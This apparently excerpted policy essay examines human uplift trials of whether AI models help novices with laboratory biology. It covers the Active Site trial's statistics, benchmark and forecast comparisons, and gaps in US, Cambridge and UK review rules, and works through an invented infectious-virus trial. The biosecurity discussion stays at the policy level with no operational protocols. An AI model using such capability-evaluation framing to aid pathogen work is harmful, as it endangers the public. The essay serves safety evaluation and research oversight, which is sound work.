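The Active Site trial was much more informative about large effects. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend planning an uplift study around the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold increase in success. They want at least 95% power to detect that effect, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. By a standard approximation, a trial with Active Site's baseline would need roughly 50 people per group for that power, fewer than Active Site had. The confidence interval for Active Site's main result ran from about a quarter of the internet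 group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. The trial therefore could not exclude a doubling, but it gives good evidence against a fivefold increase for these tasks, participants and models.

A fivefold threshold may be too high. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. That is a very large increase in danger, and a company might want to act well before it. To have 95% power to detect a doubling of the odds, researchers would need more than 1,100 participants, about seven times as many as Active Site enrolled. The main obstacle would be money and staff if the materials were harmless, but a trial with hazardous materials would also have to expose seven times as many people to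 them.

### Learning more from the same volunteers

Researchers can also learn more by measuring how far participants progress, as well as whether they finish. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. Their statistical model gave an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped participants get further. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

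The 21 steps aren't independent evidence, since anyone who reaches a late step in a task has usually completed the earlier ones. Active Site acknowledges that success at a single task is a less direct guide to whether someone could complete all of them. Even so, these finer measures suggest that AI gave some help that didn't show up in the main result, and collecting them put nobody at extra risk.

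Researchers from SecureBio and RAND later learned more from the trial without recruiting more participants, by studying the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). They concentrated on the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method before doing any bench work. They expected AI to be especially useful for this choice because it was a purely computational problem.

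Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 of the 77 people in the AI group had made choices that could have produced the correct DNA. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 as requesting the correct pieces, but many of those 56 had also requested wrong pieces and used those at the bench. Others chose the right pieces but the wrong method. Since only 12 people made the correct DNA, the count of 56 had made it look as though most people failed because they lacked hands-on skill.

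The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore up to 41% (12 of 29), compared with 21% (12 of 56) on the original count. If the models had given good advice to all 60 people who requested materials, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about a third of the AI group would have completed the task, compared with 18% of the internet group. That projection is probably too high, because people who made the right choices may also have been better at bench work. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that those who made the wrong choices might have failed even with good advice.

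Their finding still changes what the trial seems to show, because a company can fix bad advice by releasing a better model, while a lack of practical skill will hold novices back until they get practice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the consequential mistakes and handled poorly written questions much better. The researchers think future trials could show more uplift.

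### Whether anyone acts on the results

Companies have at least promised to pay attention to uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues quote OpenAI's commitment to track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats, and similar promises from Anthropic and Google. Uplift studies have also affected safeguards at least once, in the stricter designation of Claude Opus 4.

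But companies don't always wait for a trial. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. Benchmark results heavily influence such decisions, according to the article. A trial has little immediate value if the company already has strong safeguards and would keep them whatever the result. The Zika panel had a similar doubt about sponsors who wouldn't wait for a challenge trial.

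The clearest reported effect of the Active Site trial was on people's beliefs. METR reports that the result surprised most of the experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records), and that several people somewhat lowered their estimates of the current risk. The Forecasting Research Institute found that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the result and each other's forecasts. Agreement can help a company or government reach a decision, but neither finding shows that anyone changed a safeguard.

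Lower estimates could also lead to useful decisions. A company might stop blocking harmless biology questions or move staff to a more serious danger. But a null result justifies relaxing protections only if the trial can rule out any uplift worth worrying about. The Active Site trial couldn't rule out a doubling of the odds, and developers have since released successors to the models it tested.

Governments are also paying for this kind of evidence. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial that the UK AI Security Institute commissioned to measure how much AI helps people below expert level with hacking. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants. A RAND-led team writes, in an abstract published by the testing company Signature Science (2026), that decision-makers increasingly use uplift studies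 when they deploy and govern advanced AI. A government that commissions a study is interested in the result, but may not change its policy because of it.

Some safeguards are worth adopting without waiting for an uplift trial, because they make sense whatever the trial finds. For example, the United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA to deter bioterrorism, according to a headline in Homeland Security Newswire's selection of articles. Such rules could stop someone who learned biology from a textbook as well as someone who learned it from an AI system.

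METR thinks companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, and consider in advance which results should trigger their use. This could make a trial more valuable, because the company can then switch on a tested safeguard as soon as it sees a worrying result. Safety classifiers for dangerous biology probably took teams of engineers months to build, so a company that starts only after seeing such a result may leave people exposed in the meantime.

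### How long a result stays useful

By METR's count, companies launched four new leading models during the Active Site trial. Hong and colleagues published their results about six months after the last session, and by November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues had reported that newer models overcame some of the failures. The trial was therefore of limited use for deciding whether to release any particular model.

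The trial's results for the internet group should stay useful for longer. METR says that experts had disagreed a great deal about what novices could do without AI. A baseline makes it easier to interpret a large difference in a later trial. Even this baseline will become dated, because search engines now show AI summaries. The organisers had to block these, so "ordinary internet search" without AI is already becoming artificial.

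Vaccaro and colleagues suggest extending the life of old trials by using them to predict uplift from benchmark scores:

$$U \approx \beta_1 B_1 + \beta_2 B_2 + \cdots + \beta_n B_n$$

Here $U$ is the uplift, each $B$ is a model's score on a benchmark, and each $\beta$ is a weight that researchers estimate from earlier human trials. A company could put a new model's scores into the formula and run another trial only as a spot check, or if the predicted uplift crossed a set threshold. This would reduce the number of volunteers needed over time. But researchers can't estimate several weights reliably from a handful of laboratory trials, and the relationship between scores and uplift may differ for a new kind of model.

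METR's proposal for regular trials also depends on companies being able to reverse a release. If a trial finds uplift after a company has put a model online, the company can tighten its safeguards. That doesn't work once anyone can download the weights, because other people will have copies that the developer can't change. A trial would need to finish before the weights are released to have much effect on the danger from that model. A later trial would mainly help with decisions about the next model.

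### Safer ways to get an answer

Benchmarks are the obvious alternative to a trial, and researchers keep making them more like laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) introduces 100 routine tasks that test whether AI agents can interpret raw experimental data. Simulations can resemble laboratory work more closely. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a Sequitur Research test that measured how much OpenAI's model could do on its own when it had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory.

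Evaluators can run tests like these before every release without putting anyone in a laboratory, but the tests don't measure how well a person can use the model. According to Hindustan Times, experts averaged 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own. Anyone relying on those figures would probably have expected novices with AI to do much better in the Active Site trial than they did.

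Expert judgement was also a poor substitute for the trial. Experts and superforecasters surveyed before the results came out predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish the core sequence. Both forecasts were far too high, and AI didn't provide the large benefit the forecasters expected.

Analysing transcripts carries no physical risk, but the transcripts have to come from a trial. Researchers could also put earlier participants' questions to new models and check whether the advice has improved, but they wouldn't learn how a novice would react to the better advice or what they would ask next. Predicting uplift from benchmarks also depends on earlier trials. Researchers therefore more plausibly need an occasional human trial to check these other methods than a trial for every model.

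If people need to take part, a harmless surrogate task is usually the safest choice. But the safer the surrogate, the easier it is to doubt that its result applies to the real danger. If half the novices at Active Site had succeeded with AI, a sceptic could have objected that their virus was easier to make than a dangerous one, that they had a professional laboratory, or that they hadn't needed to buy anything suspicious. A company might then refuse to adopt costly safeguards until somebody ran a more realistic trial.

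Failure at an easy surrogate is often more informative than success. If novices with AI can't make a harmless virus in a well-equipped laboratory, they are unlikely to make a more difficult and dangerous one in a garage. This isn't certain, because an attacker could spend longer than eight weeks or get help from other people. Still, harmless surrogates can provide useful reassurance while most novices fail at them, and the pressure to use something more dangerous should grow only when many start to succeed.

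Organisers can often make a trial more realistic without making it much more hazardous. They could give participants more time, better training in using AI, a larger reward for success, or a bare room to equip with approved materials. But using an infectious organism may reveal little more about participants' skill while creating a new danger.

### Whether novices are the right people to test

Vaccaro and colleagues want harmful-uplift studies to become standard practice. They object that red-teaming usually ends once a model produces harmful content, before anyone tests whether a person could use it. They also find that existing uplift studies use incompatible methods, and that many are too small or lack a proper comparison group. They propose that studies at least compare people with ordinary tools, AI working alone, and people working with AI. They want national AI institutes to review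 study plans before data collection and keep the sensitive details private.

They expect these studies to use surrogate tasks, so their argument is strongest where good surrogates exist. It gives little support to a hazardous trial whose result might be only slightly more realistic than a surrogate task's.

Critics argue that novice trials test the wrong people. Experts know what to ask an AI system and can recognise a bad answer, so they will probably benefit from a new ability long before novices do. If companies wait for novices to succeed before strengthening their safeguards, experts may already have had dangerous help for years. Some past attackers had scientific training. Some members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with a nerve agent in 1995, had graduate degrees in chemistry and biology.

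The best reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would try to kill millions of people if given the means. A country with 300 million people without biology doctorates and 200,000 with them would have, on average, 300 dangerous novices and 0.2 dangerous experts. For the two groups to pose an equal threat, each dangerous expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as each dangerous novice. Experts could easily have that advantage while novices almost never succeed, but not if AI made success common among novices.

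Novices and experts are therefore both worth studying, because the results inform different decisions. Novice trials can show whether more people are becoming able to cause harm, while expert trials may give an earlier warning. The critics' point about experts weakens the case for treating a null result among novices as evidence that a model is safe. But it doesn't show that expert trials are worth their additional risk, especially if participants would have to work on something dangerous to make the test informative.

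An attack also takes more than laboratory ability. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that the operational side of developing a biological weapon is less well understood than the laboratory side that most evaluations test. The article notes that Aum Shinrikyo made its nerve agent but failed to spread it as planned. A large laboratory uplift might therefore raise the chance of a successful attack only slightly if other steps remained difficult. But a trial that tests only laboratory work would miss any help AI gave with those steps.

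### A worked example with invented numbers

The value of a trial depends on the chance $c$ that its result leads to a better decision and the harm $H$ that the decision would avert. Subtracting the expected harm $R$ that the trial itself causes gives its net value:

$$V = cH - R$$

Suppose a better decision about safeguards would prevent 20 expected deaths. The organisers could use a harmless surrogate or a more realistic task with an infectious organism. Every number in this example is invented:

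| | Harmless surrogate | Infectious organism |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of leading to a better decision | 4% | 4.4% |
| Expected deaths averted | 0.8 | 0.88 |
| Expected deaths caused | Almost 0 | 0.1 |
| Net expected deaths averted | About 0.8 | 0.78 |

The surrogate is slightly better than the hazardous trial, because using the infectious organism adds only 0.08 to the expected deaths averted while causing 0.1. The hazardous trial is still much better than doing nothing, since it averts almost nine times as many expected deaths as it causes. Organisers should therefore compare a hazardous trial with the best safer study available, as well as with no study.

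The answer depends heavily on the estimates. If the surrogate had only a 2% chance of improving the decision, it would avert 0.4 expected deaths, and the hazardous trial would be much better on expected deaths. With these figures, the hazardous trial results in fewer expected deaths overall if its realism raises the chance of a better decision by more than half a percentage point. This comparison does not cover whether the trial would be fair to the people who bear the risk.

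The calculation also needs to include the harm from misleading results. If either trial had a 1% chance of misleading the company into dropping a safeguard, and dropping it would cause 20 expected deaths, the trial's net value would fall by 0.2, which is twice the physical danger of the hazardous trial. A physically safe but underpowered study could therefore do more harm through false reassurance than a hazardous study does through accidents.

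Organisers can make almost any trial look worthwhile by claiming it might avert a large enough harm. If they claimed that a better decision would prevent 2,000 expected deaths, the hazardous trial would seem justified even if it raised the chance of that decision by only 1 in 10,000. The estimate of deaths prevented is hard to check, but it's easier to check whether the trial's result could affect a decision. Before enrolling anyone, the organisers can ask the company or government what it would do after each possible result. If the answer is always the same, $c$ is close to zero for that decision, and the size of the possible catastrophe doesn't help justify the trial.

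## Who should review the risk, and how

Every committee that reviews an uplift trial can approve it without anyone asking whether a participant might misuse what they learn. The committees predate such trials, and each considers only part of the danger.

### Who covers what

An institutional review board (IRB) judges the risks to participants and how the organisers get their consent. An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) judges the organisms, the procedures and the laboratory. If the organisers appoint an advisory board, it can decide what is safe to publish. The company that supplies the AI system decides which safeguards to switch off for the trial.

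None of these roles clearly covers bystanders. At OHRP's workshop, Shah noted that the Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with people, mentions risks to people outside a study only for fetuses and breastfeeding infants. An IRB could therefore comply fully with the regulation without considering risks to a volunteer's flatmate. David Lounsbury, who studies health behaviour at Albert Einstein College of Medicine, said that biosafety committees already protect many people and workplace safety committees protect laboratory staff. He suggested focusing on risks that no existing body handles.

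In an uplift trial, the risks to bystanders come mainly from the skills participants gain and from publication of the findings. Members of an institutional biosafety committee may understand laboratory hazards such as contaminated gloves but not know how to screen volunteers for dangerous motives. Institutional review boards are supposed to ignore the long-range effects of a study's findings, and no other committee has to consider them. No outside body has to approve the AI company's decision to remove safeguards from its model.

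### Whether US federal rules bind a private trial

Much of the US oversight system depends on who funds the research. OHRP oversees research that the US health department conducts or supports. The NIH Guidelines, which require institutions to have an IBC, are a condition of funding from the National Institutes of Health. According to a comparison of the current and proposed rules (NIH, 2026), the Guidelines apply to NIH-supported institutions that work with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA.

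The Guidelines could therefore cover a trial in a university laboratory but not the same trial in a rented commercial one. Hong and colleagues list three funders for the Active Site trial, none of them a federal agency: the Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. Unless Active Site had federal support for something else, these rules probably didn't require it to seek IRB or IBC review, though it sought both.

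NIH's *Request for Comment* (August 2026) proposed replacing the Guidelines with a policy covering all biohazards. The draft would extend coverage to natural organisms that cause disease in people. Institutions would have to report any confirmed or potential laboratory infection, and any release that could endanger the community. These reports would give reviewers some of the accident data they now lack. But the draft would still apply only to institutions with NIH support, so it would do little about private trials elsewhere.

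### What Cambridge requires

Local law can fill part of this gap. In 1976, during a fierce argument over recombinant DNA research, Cambridge, Massachusetts, set up a review board of residents with no experience of biological research, including a physician and a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company. According to Cambridge Day, the board ran itself like a jury and heard both sides. It recommended allowing the research if scientists followed safety guidelines adapted from NIH's, and the city council wrote this recommendation into law in 1977.

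The later ordinance, City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993), covers companies and individuals as well as universities, whoever funds them. Anyone using recombinant DNA needs a permit, which the city renews each year. Permit holders must follow the NIH Guidelines, train their workers, arrange medical surveillance and allow inspections. Their IBC must include a representative of the surrounding community and send its minutes to the city. Permit holders must report within 24 hours any accidental release that could seriously endanger workers or the public. The fine is only $300 per violation per day, but the city can close a laboratory immediately if the threat is severe.

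Active Site's participants assembled DNA in a Cambridge laboratory, so the ordinance appears to have applied. If it did, the city could have inspected the laboratory, and the IBC should have included somebody from the neighbourhood. Hong and colleagues mention the IBC only in their acknowledgements, where they thank two people by name, and don't mention a permit.

The ordinance doesn't cover unmodified natural organisms. The City of Cambridge's separate *Cambridge Biosafety Regulation* (2009) requires a permit for organisms that are in risk group 3 or 4, that an IBC says need a level 3 laboratory, or that are on the federal list of especially dangerous agents. Neither rule would usually cover a natural virus that causes only mild illness.

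For a privately funded trial in Cambridge, at an institution with no federal research money, the position is roughly this:

| Source of harm to bystanders | Who could review it | Whether these rules require a review |
|---|---|---|
| Accident or infection involving recombinant DNA | IBC and the city | Yes |
| Accident or infection involving a mild natural organism | IBC | No |
| Skills that a participant later misuses | Security specialists | No |
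| Publication | Advisory board or journal | No |

### Whether IRBs should take on bystanders

At OHRP's workshop, Kimmelman argued that IRBs should consider risks to bystanders, because he saw no other established mechanism that could. To keep the extra work manageable, he wanted them to ask only three questions:

1. Does the study pose a risk to bystanders?
2. Do legitimate and effective arrangements already exist to manage that risk?
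3. If not, is the researchers' own plan good enough, or do they need to revise it?

Kimmelman thought an IRB should judge which body has the competence and authority to handle a particular risk, then delegate as much of this work as possible. He also wanted researchers to track and report harm to bystanders, since they may not notice it unless they look for it.

In the Active Site trial, an IRB could have answered the second question for laboratory accidents by pointing to the IBC. It could not have pointed to anyone for the misuse of skills, so it would have had to ask the organisers for a plan. They could reasonably have replied in a sentence that the techniques were ordinary. In a trial that taught a hazardous process, the question would have no easy answer, and the IRB would discover this before anyone enrolled.

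Resnik was more concerned with what researchers should do about a risk they had found. They can build precautions into the study, ask participants to protect other people, exclude some participants, or ask third parties for consent. He saw difficulties with most of these options. He questioned whether participants should be responsible for protecting others, and noted that exclusion can be unfair and that a third party can refuse. Reviewers would then ask whether the remaining risk is reasonable given the value of the research, whether it is more than minimal, and whether the research is too risky. Resnik called this an overall moral judgement. He observed that people see a risk differently when they impose it on others than when they take it themselves, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to enthusiastic organisers.

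Hausman doubted that IRBs would do this well. They already have too much work, and different boards would handle the same problem differently. Their members might also apply principles meant for participants to bystanders. Many risks to third parties come from studies with no human subjects or from activities other than research, and how to distribute those risks is a question of political philosophy. Hausman called these "powerful considerations", but he couldn't see what other institution could do the job.

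Resnik worried that if IRBs refused to review the risk, the task would pass to their institutions' lawyers and risk managers, who might block important research to protect the institution. Eyal suggested training and guidance for IRBs and warned against building an elaborate system before anyone had evidence of what was needed.

Kimmelman's proposal seems workable despite Hausman's doubts because it requires little of an IRB. The board only has to notice when nobody has considered how likely a former participant is to build a weapon, send that question to people with security experience, and withhold approval until they answer. The proposal doesn't cover private trials that don't have to use an IRB. AI companies could cover many of these by withholding models that lack the usual safeguards until the organisers show that somebody competent has reviewed each route to harm. This wouldn't work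 for models whose weights anyone can download.

### How independent were Active Site's reviewers?

Active Site's advisory board authorised publication, and two of its ten members represented funders. One came from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the companies that made the models in the trial. Hong and colleagues also thank employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for help with the study's design and operations.

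None of this shows that anyone interfered. The organisers registered their plans in advance, and the people assessing the samples didn't know which group had produced them, so a funder would have found it hard to distort the results. But these precautions don't ensure that the results are published. A company might want to delay a finding that its model helps novices make viruses, and could sincerely describe the delay as a security measure.

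Such people are worth including in the board's meetings because they know how the models work, and because a company may be more willing to act on a trial it helped to plan. They could attend and advise but leave before the vote on publication. It would also help to agree beforehand that the board may remove dangerous details but may not suppress the main result. If the board thinks the main result is too dangerous to publish, it could send that result to a government body instead.

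The people who approve the trial itself should have no stake in whether it goes ahead. A commercial IRB may not want to lose the organisers as a customer, since they choose it and usually pay it. University boards also have a reason to be lenient, because their members' colleagues want to do the research. Organisers who approach a second board should have to disclose what the first one decided.

Outsiders also need to see enough of a review to judge it. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the health department does not always share with the public key information about its reviews of risky pathogen research. The organisers of an uplift trial could publish the reviewers' names, their interests and a summary of their reasons, leaving out anything that would help an attacker.

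### Rules on dangerous biological research

US rules on dangerous pathogen research have changed a lot since 2025. A 2024 policy covering research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential and other easily misused work was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, the president ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement took more than 14 months.

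The new policy, which the United States Government (2026) issued on July 20, prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The ban covers research that could cause significant negative consequences for society and that seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist treatment, or recreating an extinct one. If a study might meet this definition, a single national panel must review it before a federal agency can fund it.

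The policy's rules on independence are stricter than those of Active Site's board. An institution proposing such work needs a review committee of at least five experts with no conflicts of interest, and the policy encourages including local residents on the committee. The national panel must name its members, confirm they have no conflicts of interest, and report publicly each year on its recommendations. It may also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers declared their work outside the policy.

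But the policy wouldn't have covered Active Site's trial, and it would rarely cover any uplift trial, because its definition depends on what researchers do to an organism, regardless of what participants learn. The policy would cover a trial that asked novices to make a virus more transmissible, for example. But a trial could have them practise growing an unmodified pathogen, or teach them a complete hazardous process using harmless materials, without falling under the policy.

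Private funding creates another gap. Institutions that receive federal money for the life sciences must look for potentially dangerous work that others fund, and report it every year. The government only "strongly encourages" institutions without federal money to adopt similar oversight, and says that stopping all such research would require new legislation. As late as November 2026, the law firm Jones Day (2026) wrote that a working group would explore measures on private research.

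The American Society for Microbiology said the policy's broad categories could shut down research the country needs to respond to outbreaks (Infection Control Today, 2026). The policy could therefore be too broad for ordinary virology and still not cover the skills that make an uplift trial dangerous. Homeland Security Newswire lists a proposal by Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey in *Nature* to update dual-use policies for the risks from AI. An update that covered uplift trials would have to consider what people learn as well as what happens to the organism.

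The new US standard for screening DNA orders, which applies from October 13, 2026, also concerns materials. Suppliers must look for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if these don't resemble anything on a government list. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, reported that the promised guidance still hadn't appeared 11 days before the deadline. Screening could keep some dangerous material out of a trial, but it can't control what participants learn from the harmless material.

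British safety law depends less on who funds the work. The Health and Safety at Work Act requires employers to protect people outside their workforce from the risks of their activities, so far as is reasonably practicable. Employers must also notify the national safety regulator before they first work with organisms in hazard groups 2 to 4 or first use premises for genetic modification. A British laboratory new to such work would therefore have to notify the regulator about the mild natural virus that Cambridge's two rules would miss. These duties don't cover a skill that someone misuses years later.

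Britain is also setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in computing, credits and other support from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the government's description, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, the lab will work on detecting outbreaks and speeding up vaccines and treatments, with no role in approving trials. If it took on that role, its dependence on two AI companies would raise the same concern as the funders' seats on Active Site's board.

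The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits countries from developing biological weapons but allows peaceful and protective research. It has no inspectorate that could review a trial. The World Health Organization's 2022 guidance on responsible life science research is voluntary.

### Reviewing an invented trial

Suppose a nonprofit in Cambridge has run a trial in which half the novices who had AI grew a harmless virus. The AI company that paid for the trial replies that real pathogens are harder to handle, and declines to add expensive safeguards. The nonprofit proposes to repeat the trial with a natural virus that gives healthy adults two days of stomach trouble and can spread within a household. Sixty novices, half of them with AI, would each attend 20 four-hour sessions.

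The reviewers first ask whether anyone needs the result. They have the company state in writing what it would do, and it promises to add the safeguards if at least a third of the AI group succeeds, so the trial could now change a decision. One reviewer might still object that the company could act on the evidence it already has, and that it wants to put the neighbours at risk to avoid an expense. Another might answer that a needless safeguard would also hurt people, by blocking scientists who use the model for medical research.

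If the stomach virus grows in much the same way as the harmless one, using it would mainly add the need for novices to avoid infecting themselves. The organisers could safely test whether novices can do this by telling them to treat the harmless virus as infectious, and adding a harmless dye that glows under special light to show what ended up on gloves, phones and door handles. They could also pay novices a bonus for avoiding contamination.

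In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at RAND, says that showing AI can help someone build an influenza virus is "often not possible or advisable because of clear biosafety concerns". A stomach virus is much less dangerous than influenza can be, but the dye would probably answer most of the question without making anyone ill. Many reviewers would send the proposal back at this point. The organisers might reply that people behave differently when they could get sick. That is plausible, and a reviewer who thinks the difference could change the result would go on to consider the risks.

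The trial would involve 4,800 hours of work. At the rate that Lipsitch and Inglesby report for professional laboratories, that would produce about 0.02 infections. Suppose novices have ten times as many accidents, each infected novice has a 20% chance of infecting someone at home, and the virus kills 1 in 10,000 of the people who catch it. Then:

$$\text{expected infections among novices} \approx 0.23$$

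$$\text{expected infections at home} \approx 0.23 \times 0.2 \approx 0.05$$

$$\text{expected deaths at home} \approx \frac{0.05}{10{,}000} = 0.000005$$

If each infection at home led to 50 more, the expected deaths among outsiders would rise to about 0.0002. The factor of ten is a guess, and a frail person would face a much higher risk than average. The organisers could exclude volunteers who live with babies, pregnant women or anyone with a weakened immune system. But they would have to ask about flatmates' health, which the flatmates may not want to share, and some volunteers would lose paid work because of who they live with.

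Reviewers could reasonably disagree about these figures. Each novice would have about a 0.4% chance of infection, and people catch stomach viruses in ordinary life, so one reviewer might call the risk minimal. A reviewer who wants near-zero risk to outsiders would reject the trial unless the novices stayed on site until they could no longer infect anyone. A third, who requires the risk to be reasonable, might accept the numbers but still reject the trial because the organisers haven't tried the dye.

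A security specialist needs to review separately the skills the trial would teach. Growing this virus may teach little that growing the harmless one didn't, but the novices would also practise protecting themselves from infection, which would be useful to someone working with a deadlier organism. The specialist might consider this trivial, since nursing students learn something similar. If not, the organisers could assign the infectious stages to trained staff, but the trial would then lose much of its purpose.

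If the trial went ahead, the organisers would tell the other tenants, the participants' households and a local clinic which virus they were using and what symptoms to look for. Staff at any outside company that tests samples should know too. Reviewers might disagree about whether the notice should mention the AI systems. Leaving them out would make the notice less attractive to someone looking for dangerous knowledge, but neighbours who found out later might feel deceived.

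The reviewers should fix the stopping rules before the first session:

- One confirmed infection among the novices stops all work with the virus until the IBC finds the cause.
- One infection outside the laboratory that probably came from the trial ends it.
- The safety officer can stop a session without asking the organisers or the company.
- Nobody may relax the entry test because too many novices fail it.

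The AI group might have more accidents than the other group, and organisers who don't know who is using AI would miss the pattern. An independent monitor should therefore see the accident reports by group. Health checks would have to continue after the last session for longer than the virus takes to cause symptoms. Some reviewers would find the second rule too strict, because a single case of diarrhoea could mean that everyone had taken the risk for nothing. But the article in The Irish Times also quotes David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, who warns that one mistake could destroy the public's remaining trust in science. Reviewers who share that worry would keep the rule.

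The plan has to include compensation because an injured neighbour may get nothing under negligence law, as Fernandez Lynch described it, if the organisers took reasonable care. The organisers should promise to pay for medical care and lost wages whether or not they were at fault.

It may be hard to prove where an infection came from, since stomach viruses are common. Genetic typing could help if the trial's strain differs from local strains. When the evidence is unclear, the organisers should probably pay. Twenty mistaken payments of $1,000 would cost $20,000, about 1% of what the Active Site trial cost. Reviewers may find it harder to agree on whether the promise should cover a crime that a former participant commits ten years later. The organisers could hardly insure against the worst cases, and perhaps they shouldn't run a trial if they can't insure against its worst case.

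The organisers should also agree on a publication plan before anyone knows the results. They would commit to publishing the success rates and every accident, even if AI made no difference. They would withhold the transcripts but let outside researchers apply to study them. A board without the company's representatives would decide how precisely to describe the steps at which novices failed. Some members would want enough detail for other companies to fix their models, while others would worry about telling an attacker which steps to get help with.

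A majority vote would be a poor way to decide, because several people with no knowledge of biosafety could outvote the one who has it. The IBC and the security reviewer should each be able to block the trial over concerns in their own field, and dissenting members should record their reasons. For this proposal, the reviewers should ask the organisers to run the version with the dye first. If the novices spread the dye to everything they touch, the company will learn that they would handle a pathogen badly, without anyone being infected.
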